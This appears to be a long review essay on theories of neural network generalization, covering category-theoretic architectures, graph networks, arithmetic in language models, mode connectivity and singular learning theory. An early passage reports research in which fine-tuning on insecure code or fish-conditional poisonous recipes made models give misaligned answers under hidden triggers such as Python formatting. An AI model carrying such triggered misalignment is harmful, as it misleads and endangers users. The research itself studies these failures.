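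However, PutPut still allows a put that flips the picture only when it changes a shape to or from red. Going from red to green then flips the picture once, with or without a stop at blue, and PutPut also holds for every other sequence of colours. For an attribute with only two values, such as smiling or not smiling, PutPut doesn't exclude even the original loophole. Fan and colleagues also propose a discriminator that penalises unrealistic pictures, but an upside-down rectangle looks realistic.

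They acknowledge that their strongest set of equations doesn't guarantee the smallest possible edit. All three of their picture experiments used PutPut, and the networks learned the intended edits even though the equations also allow larger ones. Something other than the equations must have favoured that solution, so the experiments' success is weaker support than it first appears for the view that the training objective determines behaviour.

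An engineer can add equations for a language model by adding training data. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, which amount to a second equation over a second distribution. GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers to the usual test questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When the same questions came with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, the rate was 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1, with only 20% insecure code in the mix. Questions about life that asked for answers in a coding format belonged to neither distribution, so neither equation constrained the answers.

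The order of training changed the size of the effect. When the researchers trained GPT-4o first on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, misalignment under the coding format fell to 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without that format. In another experiment, they trained models on recipes that were poisonous only if they contained fish. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, and never to one who was bored on a road trip.

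Adding equations works well when the designer knows which cases are missing, as with the randomly placed coins. In this case, the designer would have to guess that Python formatting or fishing could change a model's character. Dubiński and colleagues think people who haven't seen the misaligned training data are unlikely to guess such triggers, and searching for all of them may be impractical. Fan and colleagues leave the network's design and the distribution of the data, two of the missing influences, to future versions of the theory.

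## Network designs derived from category theory, and how they generalize

A network's design limits what it can compute, whatever weights training finds, but Fan and colleagues' theory of training objectives left the design out. In *Categorical Deep Learning is an Algebraic Theory of All Architectures*, Gavranović, Lessard, Dudzik and colleagues (2024) propose category theory as a general language for describing these designs. They argue that existing frameworks either state the constraints a network should satisfy or list the operations that implement it, and that a guiding theory has to connect the two. They support this with derivations rather than experiments.

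### From a group action to equivariance

A group is a collection of transformations that includes doing nothing and an inverse for every transformation. For an image with two pixels (x₁, x₂), the simplest interesting group contains e, which does nothing, and s, which swaps the pixels.

The categorical account begins with a monad. This is a functor M from a category to itself, together with a unit X → M(X) and a multiplication M(M(X)) → M(X) that obey identity and associativity laws. For a group G, M(X) is G × X, the set of pairs (g, x) in which a transformation g is waiting to act on a piece of data x:

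- The unit sends x to (e, x).
- The multiplication merges two waiting transformations into one, sending (g, (h, x)) to (gh, x).

An algebra for this monad carries out the waiting transformation. It is a map G × X → X, written g·x, for which e·x = x and g·(h·x) = (gh)·x. A homomorphism from one algebra to another is a map f that respects the transformations:

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

This property is equivariance. If we transform the input, the output transforms to match. (The section on invariance dealt with optimisers and coordinates on the weights, whereas equivariance is a property of the function that the network computes.)

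Suppose a linear layer sends a two-pixel image (x₁, x₂) to (ax₁ + bx₂, cx₁ + dx₂). If swapping the inputs must always swap the outputs, then a = d and b = c. This constraint ties the weights together, leaving two free weights instead of four. The same reasoning applied to shifts of larger images leads to convolutional layers.

Equivariance can determine how a network generalizes. Suppose the only training example has input (1, 0) and target (2, 3). Fitting it sets a = 2 and c = 3 in the unconstrained layer but leaves b and d at their starting values. If those are zero, the layer outputs (0, 0) for the new input (0, 1). The equivariant layer must also have d = 2 and b = 3, so it outputs (3, 2) for the same input.

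This constraint, unlike the averaged equations in the previous section, holds on every input, including those not in the training data. It helps only if the task has the symmetry. If the correct output for (0, 1) were (0, 0), the equivariant layer could not fit both examples.

### Recurrent networks as maps on lists

Groups can't describe most computation, because programs often destroy information. For example, many different road maps give the same table of shortest distances, so nobody can recover the map from the table. Gavranović, Lessard and colleagues therefore drop the requirement that operations have inverses.

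Lists are their main example. A list with elements from A is either empty or a first element followed by another list. The functor F(X) = 1 + A × X expresses this choice between nothing and a pair. An algebra for F consists of a set X, a starting value r₀ in X and a rule r₁: A × X → X. A structure-preserving map f from lists to X has to satisfy

- f(empty list) = r₀
- f(first element h, remaining list t) = r₁(h, f(t))

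Functional programmers call such a map a fold. With r₀ = 0 and r₁(h, s) = h + s, it adds up the list, so [2, 5, 1] becomes 2 + (5 + (1 + 0)) = 8. Each choice of r₀ and r₁ gives exactly one fold.

If r₁ also takes weights, it becomes the cell of a recurrent network, and the fold applies this cell once for each element. A list of three elements would normally need three sets of weights, but copying one set p to (p, p, p) ties them. Gavranović, Lessard and colleagues prove that when a parametrised algebra satisfies suitable laws, its parameters come with operations for copying and discarding. For ordinary sets of weights, the only such operations are duplicating the weights exactly and deleting them. Fong and colleagues had already shown how to train tied weights with their copying learner, and this theorem explains why a recurrent design ties them.

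The theorem doesn't imply that a network trained on short lists will work on long ones. Suppose a network meant to sum a list uses the cell r₁(h, s) = h + ws, where h is the current element and s is the running total. With w = 0.99, it gives 1.99 for a list of two ones, close to the correct 2, but only 63.4 for a list of a hundred ones. Every value of w satisfies the fold equations, so the categorical structure guarantees that the same cell runs at every step, but training still has to find the right cell.

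### Graph networks and dynamic programming

The closest experiments concern graph neural networks, in which each node of a graph updates its state using messages from its neighbours. Researchers had suggested that these networks suit dynamic programming, which solves a problem by combining solutions to smaller ones. The idea, called algorithmic alignment, is that a network should learn an algorithm from fewer examples if its parts match the algorithm's steps. Dudzik and Veličković (2022) aimed to make this match precise in *Graph Neural Networks are Dynamic Programmers*.

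They use the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which finds shortest paths from a starting point. Suppose a node's current distance estimate is 9. One neighbour is at distance 3 along a road of length 4, and another is at distance 5 along a road of length 1. The algorithm replaces 9 with min(9, 3 + 4, 5 + 1) = 6. Dudzik and Veličković split this update into three operations, which together they call an integral transform:

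1. Copy each neighbour's value to the connecting edge.
2. Combine the values on the edge into a message, in this case by addition.
3. Combine the messages that arrive at the node, in this case by taking the minimum.

A graph network follows the same diagram, with a learned function in the second step and usually a sum or maximum in the third. The survey *Towards a Categorical Foundation of Deep Learning* (2024) notes that these two examples illustrate the correspondence but are not a full formal proof of it.

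The diagram did suggest a new design. Some networks update edges as well as nodes, and a common version sends the same message to both. This doesn't fit the diagram, where the arrow from messages to destinations must be a function, so each message can have only one destination. For algorithms that compute a value for each pair of nodes by trying every intermediate node, Dudzik and Veličković proposed messages that involve three nodes at once.

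They compared this triple-message design with the common version on the CLRS benchmark, where networks learn to execute classical algorithms. The test inputs lie outside the training distribution, mainly because they are larger.

| Algorithm | Pair messages | Triple messages |
|---|---|---|
| Dijkstra | 59.6% | 68.5% |
| Maximum subarray | 8.3% | 9.1% |
| Floyd–Warshall | 7.5% | 9.0% |
| Insertion sort | 15.4% | 24.7% |
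| Matrix chain order | 67.6% | 70.8% |
| Optimal search tree | 53.0% | 54.6% |
| Average | 35.2% | 39.4% |

With a stronger base network and 27 tasks, the average rose from 35.0% to 39.1% on edge-centred tasks and from 35.4% to 36.3% on the others. This fits the prediction that edge-centred tasks would benefit most.

The gain is modest. The new design still fails on more than nine-tenths of Floyd–Warshall, an algorithm that finds the shortest path between every pair of nodes and is the standard example of one that needs triple messages. Triple messages also take more computation, since a fully connected graph of 16 nodes has 256 ordered pairs but 4,096 ordered triples. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of a better match to the algorithm from that of more computation.

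### Carrying and asynchronous computation

In an ordinary graph network, every node sends messages at every step, even if its state hasn't changed. Dudzik, von Glehn and colleagues asked when a network would give the same output if its nodes handled messages one at a time, as they arrived (*Asynchronous Algorithmic Alignment with Cocycles*, 2023).

Their illustration is a single decimal digit. When an instruction m changes the digit s, the node passes on a carry δₘ(s). Handling two instructions separately has to produce the same total carry as handling them together:

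δₙ₊ₘ(s) = δₙ(m·s) + δₘ(s)

Here m·s is the digit after the first instruction. Mathematicians call a function with this property a 1-cocycle. For example, if the digit is 7, adding 5 gives 12, which leaves the digit 2 and carries 1. Adding 9 then gives 11, which leaves 1 and carries another 1. Adding 14 to 7 at once gives 21, which leaves the same digit and the same total carry of 2. Dudzik and colleagues prove that a node's output doesn't depend on how messages are grouped exactly when its rule for passing on information is a 1-cocycle.

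They then tested three designs on all 30 CLRS tasks:

- The first adds up incoming messages, so their order doesn't matter.
- The second takes the maximum of the messages and the node's current state, so a repeated message changes nothing. A node at 5 that receives 8 twice moves to 8, whereas adding would give 21.
- The third also restricts the function that creates messages, so that the network can call it before its inputs are complete.

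The overall ranking by average score over six runs on out-of-distribution inputs matched the theory, with the third design best and the first worst. Dudzik and colleagues report the scores only in a chart. On searches that visit one node at a time, the third design reduced the variation between runs or generalized better than the second.

The experiment has some weaknesses as a test of the theory. The first two designs differ in whether they use a sum or a maximum, and researchers already knew that the maximum works well for learning algorithms. The third could include an extra layer, chosen separately for each task. All three were simplified networks without triple messages, so the results don't show an advance over the strongest networks of the time. Carrying in addition motivates the theory, but none of the designs was an attempt to make a language model add.

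### Can language models add?

Dudzik made a much stronger claim about arithmetic in the Machine Learning Street Talk podcast *Making deep learning perform real algorithms with Category Theory* (2025): "Language models cannot do addition. Not really." His example was a row of eights plus a row of ones ending in 2, such as 8888 + 1112 = 10000. He said ChatGPT recognises this pattern but fails when an eight is changed to a seven. In 8788 + 1112 = 9900, for instance, the chain of carries stops at the 7.

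This is wrong as a general claim. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 98.4% on addition and 97.8% on multiplication when it reasoned at length, but 76.6% and 14.2% with minimal reasoning.

The claim is closer to the truth for models that answer immediately. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models to add two random numbers of up to 100 digits and write just the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. Letting Gemini run code removed most of its errors.

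Carrying explains many of these mistakes, but not all. Most of Claude's errors occurred next to columns that summed to 9 or 10, where a small slip can change whether to carry. These errors looked independent of one another. With a 2% chance of a slip at each such column, a sum with ten of them would come out right about 82% of the time. GPT-5 and Gemini more often misaligned the two numbers, which a better rule for carrying wouldn't fix. GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which Bie and colleagues attribute to its input splitting numbers into groups of three digits.

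Newer experiments support the narrower point about misleading patterns. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tested three versions of a model, which scored 96.8 to 100% when a carry ran through every digit but 65.6 to 73.8% when the digits suggested a long chain of carries that didn't occur. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) found that a simple classifier could usually recover the correct column sums from a model's internal activity, which suggests that most errors come from the carries. *Close enough?* (2026) reports that multiplication is also more accurate without carries.

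Researchers have improved arithmetic without categorical designs. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) trained LSTM and Mamba networks, which read their input in sequence, on demonstrations of long addition that used a tool for moving around the input. After training on five-digit numbers, the networks added thousand-digit numbers perfectly. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) wrote exact arithmetic circuits directly into the weights of two pretrained models, without gradient training. Each model then solved 1,193 of 1,200 problems with numbers of up to six digits. This suggests that a language model's weights can hold a correct procedure for numbers of this size, even if ordinary training doesn't produce it.

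Dudzik argues that computation should be built into the model because a long chain of reasoning may need many small calculations, and calling a tool for each would be inefficient. This argument doesn't depend on the stronger claim. *A Group Theoretic Analysis of the Symmetries Underlying Base Addition* (2025) studies the related question of how easily networks learn different rules for carrying. It uses group cohomology, the branch of algebra in which cocycles arose.

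### Where the improvement comes from

Equivariant networks can be designed without category theory. Convolutional networks are decades old, and geometric deep learning, the framework that Gavranović, Lessard and colleagues generalize, derives them from group theory. A convolutional layer generalizes in the same way whether its designer started from monads, groups or the observation that an object can appear anywhere in an image.

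Category theory could still prove useful by leading someone to a design that others had missed. The second asynchronous design is weak evidence for this, because it is almost identical to PathGNN, a network from 2020. Triple messages are better evidence, although the Floyd–Warshall formula might have suggested them without category theory, since it already compares a direct path between two nodes with a path through a third. The strongest evidence is the third asynchronous design, whose message function Dudzik and colleagues derived from an algebraic condition.

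In each case the improvement comes from the architecture. The networks were trained by ordinary gradient descent, and the lenses and learners of the earlier sections were not used to choose the architectures. Based on the theory, the third design would have used a layer built from maximums and additions. Such a layer gives most weights a gradient of zero, so Dudzik and colleagues had to replace the maximum with a smooth approximation to suit gradient descent.

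### A theorem that covers every feed-forward network

Pugh, Grundy and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Neural Networks via Coherent Functors*, describe a network design as a logical theory, meaning a set of axioms, written in coherent logic. This logic is built from "and", "or", "there exists", true and false. A coherent category has enough structure to interpret such statements, and a coherent functor preserves that structure.

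They prove that every dense feed-forward design over floating-point numbers corresponds to a coherent category G. (In a dense network, each neuron receives input from the whole previous layer.) The functors from G to sets that preserve G's logical structure are exactly the networks with that design. For example, if a design multiplies its input by one weight w, each value of w gives a different functor.

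A second coherent category, D, describes tables of inputs and outputs, and a functor ι: D → G maps it into G, the theory of the network. Composing a network G → Set with ι gives the table of everything the network computes. Training is the reverse problem of finding a network G → Set that extends a given table D → Set along ι. Pugh and colleagues also cover designs with fixed or tied weights, including convolutional ones.

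Equivariance affects generalization because it rules out some functions. This theorem, however, applies equally to a network that has learned a task, one that has memorised its training data and one with random weights, so it can't distinguish good networks from bad ones. It also doesn't yet describe training by loss, because the category Pugh and colleagues use has only reversible comparisons between functors, and "this network fits better than that one" isn't reversible. They leave this problem to future work, and even a solution would only identify the networks with the lowest loss.

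### Architectures with built-in preferences

A network's design can guarantee a symmetry, and perhaps it can also guarantee a goal. CyberCat Institute's *Learning with Invariant Preferences*, written a few weeks after the categorical deep learning paper, proposes architectures that provably act on preferences chosen by the designer, whatever they learn. This guarantee would be a first line of defence alongside supervision and interpretability.

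This would address goal formation more directly than any other work described so far, because it would exclude trained models with the wrong preferences. However, it is a research pitch with no theorem or experiment, and it had no funding when it appeared. The first step would be to study how the preferences that a model's actions optimise relate to the loss that training optimises. The essay suggests that describing preferences will require coalgebras, the mirror image of algebras, because preferences concern a network's output rather than its input.

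Preferences are harder to build in than symmetries. We can check a symmetry equation such as f(g·x) = g·f(x) using only the network and its inputs, but a preference for reaching the coin concerns what happens in the world after the network acts. An agent can act only on its own model of the world. The CyberCat Institute acknowledges that any guarantee about the agent's preferences would be only as good as this model, and that an agent might learn to deceive itself. An agent guaranteed to want the coin could still run to the wall if it was wrong about where the coin was.

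## Two measured quantities said to predict generalization

Networks with the same design and nearly the same loss can still generalize differently. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) reports on 266 pretraining runs with different random seeds, each stopped at almost exactly the same loss on held-out data and then given the same fine-tuning. The networks' generalization scores ranged from 0.078 to 0.453. Predicting such differences requires measuring something other than the loss itself. A proposal from category theory classifies training runs by the paths they take, and one from Bayesian statistics measures how the loss behaves around the final weights.

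### Homotopy classes of training runs

In *Categorical Invariants of Learning Dynamics*, Tamim (2025) defines a category in which each object is a setting of a network's weights, together with the data and the loss, and each arrow is a training run from one setting to another. A functor sends each setting to the function that the network's second-to-last layer computes, and each run to how this function changes during the run. The functor preserves composition for any path through the weights, even a random walk, so by itself it only restates training in categorical terms.

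Tamim conjectures that homotopic training runs lead to similar test errors. In topology, two paths with the same start and end are homotopic if one can deform continuously into the other while both endpoints stay fixed. Tamim also reports an experiment in which 100 two-layer networks trained on MNIST fell into seven classes.

| Class | Networks | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 98.1% ± 0.3% |
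| 2 | 28 | 97.8% ± 0.4% |
| 3 | 18 | 94.2% ± 0.5% |
| 4 to 7 | 22 | below 92% |

Tamim summarizes this as a variation of less than 0.5% within classes and more than 3% between them.

The definition of homotopy can't produce these classes, because it allows the paths to pass through any weights at all. Let γ₀(s) and γ₁(s) be two runs with shared endpoints, where s marks progress along each run. As t goes from 0 to 1, the blend

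(1 − t)γ₀(s) + tγ₁(s)

deforms the first run into the second. Any two runs with shared endpoints are therefore homotopic. The conjecture has a further problem, since it compares runs that end at the same weights. Such runs produce the same network, so their test errors are equal by definition.

The experiment tested something different, because its 100 networks started from different random weights and their runs therefore didn't share endpoints. Tamim's program blends two runs with the formula above and classifies them as homotopic if the loss never exceeds 0.3. But this check includes the starting weights, where a network that guesses among ten digits has a cross-entropy loss of about 2.3. If the loss is cross-entropy, as is usual for this task, every pair would fail immediately and the program would put each of the 100 networks in its own class.

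Even taken at face value, the classes add little. The two largest contain 60 of the networks and differ by 0.3 percentage points, which is no more than the spread within each. The 3% difference appears only in comparisons with the lower classes. Tamim labels class 3 "underfitted", and underfitted networks can be identified by their high training loss alone.

Tamim's other main figure, R² = 0.82, comes from a separate test on 50 ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. It relates the gap between training and test accuracy to total persistence, a measure of how long features such as separate valleys survive as the permitted loss rises. The fitted line is

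gap = 0.12 − 0.034 × persistence

At a persistence of 50, the line predicts a gap of −1.58, which would put test accuracy 158 percentage points above training accuracy, but Tamim reports a gap of 1% for networks with a persistence above 50. The published program computes persistence only from the positions of random points around the final weights, without using the losses at those points. Apart from random variation, it would give the same value for every network of the same size, so the reported correlation can't have come from this program.

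### Paths that keep the loss low

Tamim's idea makes more sense if paths may pass only through weights with low loss. The region of such weights can have gaps, so we can ask whether two trained networks lie in the same connected piece. Researchers were already studying this question under the name mode connectivity.

Being connected isn't the same as generalizing in the same way, as two models from earlier sections show:

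- In the background section's two-weight model, the loss is zero all along the straight line from (2, 0) to (0, 2), but the prediction for the new input (1, 0) falls from 2 to 0.
- In the two-layer network w₂w₁x with input 1 and target 5, the weights (√5, √5) and (−√5, −√5) give the same function. But every path between them crosses w₁ = 0, where the loss is 12.5.

The first point also applies to real networks. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) notes that the points along a connecting curve are different functions that make different predictions on test inputs.

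The second example involves a symmetry, and large networks have many more. Reordering the hidden neurons, for instance, changes the weights but not the function, so researchers often align the neurons of two networks before comparing them. According to *BUMP* (2026), Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that, after alignment, a straight line of low loss would connect networks trained from different starting weights. Other researchers demonstrated this for some very wide networks in 2023 and, using a broader set of symmetries, for transformers in 2025.

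The conjecture doesn't seem to hold everywhere. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) found straight-line connections between fully re-initialized transformers on small datasets, but not on ImageNet or three large text datasets. The networks that did connect generalized better. Curved paths are easier to find, and *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) extends them from image classifiers to a model that generates images and one that matches images with text.

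Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, linked straight-line connections to particular ways of generalizing. They compared copies of the language model BERT that were fine-tuned on the same task and differed only in their random seed, which set the order of the data and the starting weights of the final layer. In one task, the model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Checking for shared words usually works, but fails on pairs such as "the judge thanked the lawyer" and "the lawyer thanked the judge".

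For two sets of weights θ_A and θ_B, the height of the barrier between them is the largest value, for α between 0 and 1, of

L(αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B) − [αL(θ_A) + (1 − α)L(θ_B)]

Juneja and colleagues sorted models into two groups using the highest barrier on any part of the line between each pair. Models in one group tended to rely on shared words, while those in the other were more sensitive to sentence structure. A paraphrase task produced a similar division. On sentences where relying on shared words fails, a model's group predicted its performance much better than sharpness, which is how steeply the loss rises around a solution.

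More training didn't generally move models out of the weaker group. Models near its edge sometimes crossed over, but those near its centre moved further in, so an early measurement might predict the final strategy. The measurement needs only ordinary examples, so it can be used to compare trained models with similar losses. However, the groups also differed in accuracy on ordinary examples, so the barrier wasn't the only sign that they differed. On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, outlying models were extremely rare.

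In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022), Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues claimed more generally that two models with no straight-line connection use different mechanisms. They consider mechanisms similar if the same changes to an input leave both models' outputs unaffected. The example with reversed signs shows that their claim can hold only after allowing for symmetries. They also showed that simple fine-tuning can leave a model relying on a misleading cue it learned earlier.

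Fine-tuning may rarely produce separate groups of models. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint usually stay in one connected region. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) tested 18 models, each trained twice for the same behaviour with different seeds. The behaviour persisted along the whole line between the two trained versions, although their directions had only about a sixth in common.

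None of these measurements relies on category theory. They compare networks with one another but don't explain why training would favour one connected region over another.

### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades, offers a possible reason. It is a theory of Bayesian learning for models in which many settings of the weights give the same function. Its central quantity is the learning coefficient λ, which describes how much the weights can vary around a solution with little increase in loss.

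Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume behaves like

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

apart from a possible logarithmic factor. Halving ε therefore divides the volume by about 2^λ. If the loss is quadratic in each of d weights, λ = d/2. If some changes to the weights hardly affect the loss, λ is smaller. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, give the examples w₁² + w₂², for which λ = 1, and w₁²w₂⁴, for which λ = 1/4. With the first loss, halving ε halves the available area. With the second, it removes only about 16%.

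The value of λ depends on the data as well as the network. Suppose three layers in a row share one weight w, so the network computes w³x, and the training input is always 1. If the target is 0, the solution is w = 0, the loss is ½w⁶ and λ = 1/6. If the target is 1, the solution is w = 1, the loss near it is roughly quadratic and λ = 1/2. Weights within 0.1 of the first solution keep the output within 0.001 of its target, while the second solution requires weights within about 0.0003 for the same accuracy. The range of weights that achieves this accuracy is therefore roughly 300 times as wide for the simpler function.

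For a Bayesian learner, this room affects how well the model generalizes. The learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over weights, and updates it after seeing n examples. It then averages the predictions of all the weights according to their updated probabilities, called the posterior. *Math for AI safety* (2026) states a theorem that the expected generalization error is about λ/n. With 10,000 examples, λ = 5 gives 0.0005 and λ = 50 gives 0.005. This error measures the mismatch between the learner's predictions and the distribution that produced the data, so the theorem covers new inputs from that distribution but not a change such as moving the coin in CoinRun.

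### Free energy and the position paper

A solution with a low λ can win even if it fits the data less well. For a region of weights around a solution with loss L, the free energy is minus the logarithm of a score that sets the region's posterior probability. For large n it is approximately

F ≈ nL + λ log n

The region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. The first term rewards a good fit and the second penalizes complexity. Suppose a simple solution has loss 0.10 and λ = 5, while a more accurate one has loss 0.09 and λ = 50. Ignoring smaller terms, their free energies are:

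| Examples | Simple solution | Accurate solution |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,046 | 1,361 |
| 48,600 | 4,914 | 4,914 |
| 100,000 | 10,058 | 9,576 |

The two solutions are equally probable when 0.01n = 45 log n, which is near n = 48,600. The switch from the simple solution to the accurate one is abrupt because probabilities depend exponentially on free energy. At 48,000 examples the simple solution is about 150 times as probable as the accurate one, and at 49,000 the accurate one is about 55 times as probable as the simple one.

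Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues apply this switch to alignment in their position paper *You Are What You Eat*. The accurate solution might represent the behaviour people intended, including its exceptions and edge cases, while the simple one might represent a shortcut that matches that behaviour most of the time. Even if the data specify the intended behaviour perfectly, a Bayesian learner with too few examples assigns the shortcut a higher probability.

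More data would eventually correct this only if the two solutions have different losses. If the losses are equal, as they are for "go to the coin" and "go to the end" in the original CoinRun levels, the nL terms cancel and the difference in free energy is the difference in λ multiplied by log n. If "go to the end" had the lower λ, more levels of the same kind would make a Bayesian learner prefer it more strongly.

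In the position paper, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue more broadly that training data shape the loss landscape, which guides training towards certain internal structures, and that those structures determine how the model generalizes. Most alignment methods act only on the training data, so they conclude that developers can't rely on tests alone and need to understand the steps between the data and generalization.

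They consider two objections. The first is that trial and error might continue to be enough, as it has been for most of machine learning so far. They reply that engineers built early steam engines by tinkering but needed thermodynamics once they pushed the engines to dangerous pressures. This analogy supports the need for some theory, though not for this one in particular. The second objection is that nobody may be able to understand large networks well enough. They point to recent progress in interpretability, but acknowledge that the level of understanding needed for safety may be out of reach. They also note that the theory assumes independent examples, so it doesn't directly apply to reinforcement learning, where an agent's actions affect the data it learns from. This gap matters for questions about goals.

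### What lens accounts lack

Lens accounts give the network w³x the same lens whether the target is 0 or 1, and they don't measure how many other weights would perform equally well. Singular learning theory measures this using a probability distribution over weights, so it can rank solutions that have the same loss. Because the ranking depends on the data and concerns the result of training, it is relevant to the first two questions in the background section.

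However, the theory leaves out how the implicit bias of gradient descent depends on coordinates. Lau and colleagues prove that smooth, invertible changes of coordinates leave λ unchanged. In the invariance section's example with input (1, 2) and target 5, λ is 1/2 at every perfect fit, so it can't explain why gradient descent reached (1, 2) in one set of coordinates and (2.5, 1.25) in another.

Gradient descent also isn't Bayesian inference. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) partly connects the two for a noisy variant of gradient descent, by proving that the noise pushes the weights towards solutions with a larger volume of low-loss weights around them. For ordinary training, this connection is still a hypothesis that rests mostly on experiments.

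### Estimating λ

Mathematicians know exact values of λ for only a few kinds of model, so Lau and colleagues designed an estimator for trained networks:

1. Start at the trained weights w*.
2. Take many small gradient steps with added random noise, while a penalty of strength γ keeps the weights close to w*.
3. Average the training loss over the weights visited.
4. Subtract the loss at w* and multiply by n/log n.

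With 50,000 examples, n/log n is about 4,621. If the average loss during this wandering is 0.002 above the loss at w*, the estimate is about 9.2. The increase in loss and the estimate are both smaller when more of the parameter settings near w* have nearly the same low loss.

Lau and colleagues checked the estimator on deep linear networks, where the true values of λ are known, and found it accurate for networks with up to 100 million parameters. They then trained ResNet-18 image classifiers on CIFAR-10. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum led to lower estimates of λ and higher test accuracy, even though the training loss reached zero in most cases. The true values for these classifiers are unknown, so Lau and colleagues recommend comparing estimates only between similar models.

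The estimates also depend on the procedure's settings. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) explains that the search has to cover the whole valley around w* without entering the next one, and that γ controls this. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) points out that it is hard to tell whether the search has run long enough when the correct answer is unknown. That paper gives an exact method, but only for polynomials in two variables. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls the penalty ad hoc and proposes a different measure of volume that needs far fewer samples.

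### Stages of training and grokking

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated λ throughout the training of a 3-million-parameter language model. They divided training into stages at the points where the estimate briefly levelled off, then looked for changes inside the model.

| Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|
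| 0 to 900 | learned which token tends to follow another |
| 900 to 6,500 | learned common longer sequences and began to use word position |
| 6,500 to 17,000 | formed an induction circuit, which continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text |

The researchers found similar stages with other random seeds, but no significant change in the model during the last stage. The estimates let them detect real developments without knowing in advance what to look for. Finding out what had changed still took separate measurements, and the experiment didn't establish that changes in λ caused these developments, despite the word "drives" in the paper's title.

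A second model learned to do linear regression from examples in its input. Late in training, λ fell considerably, and the model's predictions kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. A lower λ therefore doesn't guarantee better behaviour in unfamiliar conditions. Hoogland and colleagues say existing theories of how networks develop don't account for these falls in λ.

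λ also falls during grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training data and only much later begins to generalize. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, trained small networks to add numbers modulo a prime p. In an experiment with p = 53, 1,024 hidden neurons and 100 random seeds, λ rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on unseen sums increased. The estimate used only training data, and training accuracy hardly changed during this period. A standard measure of curvature followed λ at first, but rose again after the network had learned to generalize.

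Cullen and colleagues also derived formulas for λ, which fit the experiment less well. For these networks, the formulas give a λ of ½ × 1,024 × (3p − 1) = 80,896 for a typical generalizing solution and an upper limit of ½ × 1,024 × p = 27,136 for the memorizing solution. Their explanation requires the generalizing solution to have the lower λ. However, the two values aren't directly comparable, because the second formula treats the first layer as fixed. Cullen and colleagues also acknowledge that trained networks may have a lower λ than the first formula predicts. The measured fall in λ is therefore better evidence for their account than the formulas are.

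### Choosing data to change what a model learns

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) tried to control which solution training finds, rather than only observe λ. Their method uses susceptibilities, which measure how a property of the trained model, such as λ, would change if a particular training example were given slightly more weight. They can then work backwards from a desired change in the model to a change in the data.

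They first used this on the induction circuit in the same kind of language model that Hoogland and colleagues studied. When they gave zero weight to the tokens most closely associated with the circuit, it almost never formed. When they gave those tokens four times the usual weight, the circuit formed earlier, and the models often had three of the attention heads that complete it instead of one or two.

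A second experiment used sequences of brackets. The training data fitted two rules equally well. One accepts any sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other accepts only properly nested sequences. Wang and Murfet left out all sequences on which the rules disagree, such as "))((". They then measured how existing models that followed each rule responded to different examples, and made two new training sets by adding examples that both rules reject. They trained 100 models on each set.

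| Training data | Average accuracy on sequences where the rules disagree |
|---|---|
| original | 31.0% |
| extra "almost nested" sequences | 0.4% |
| extra "almost equal" sequences | 49.7% |

High accuracy here means that models follow the nesting rule. The "almost nested" sequences raised λ for that rule and barely changed it for the counting rule. As the theory predicts, all 100 models learned to count. The "almost equal" sequences worked by lowering λ for both rules, more for nesting than for counting. Wang and Murfet had expected them to work by raising λ for counting.

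Both rules satisfied the original training equation and both new ones, as Fan and colleagues define such equations, so the equations can't explain why the results differed. A difference in λ offers an explanation, which led to a successful prediction before the models were retrained. But Wang and Murfet needed models that already followed each rule to choose the new data, so their method could steer training between known solutions but couldn't have found an unknown dangerous one.

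### Weaknesses of λ as a predictor

A lower λ doesn't always identify the network that generalizes. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) compares a linear model built from sines and cosines, which had learned the pattern of a wave, with a wide network that had memorized points on it. The memorizing network had the lower λ. The two models had different designs, though, and Lau and colleagues advise against such comparisons. Comparing networks of different widths causes a similar problem. In Cullen and colleagues' experiments, λ grew in proportion to the number of hidden neurons, although networks of every width eventually generalized.

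The theory behind the estimates is also incomplete. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) notes that the relationship between generalization and λ around a particular solution has so far had experimental support but no theoretical guarantee. The λ/n theorem applies to a learner that averages over all its possible weights, not to a single network found by gradient descent, which is what engineers deploy.
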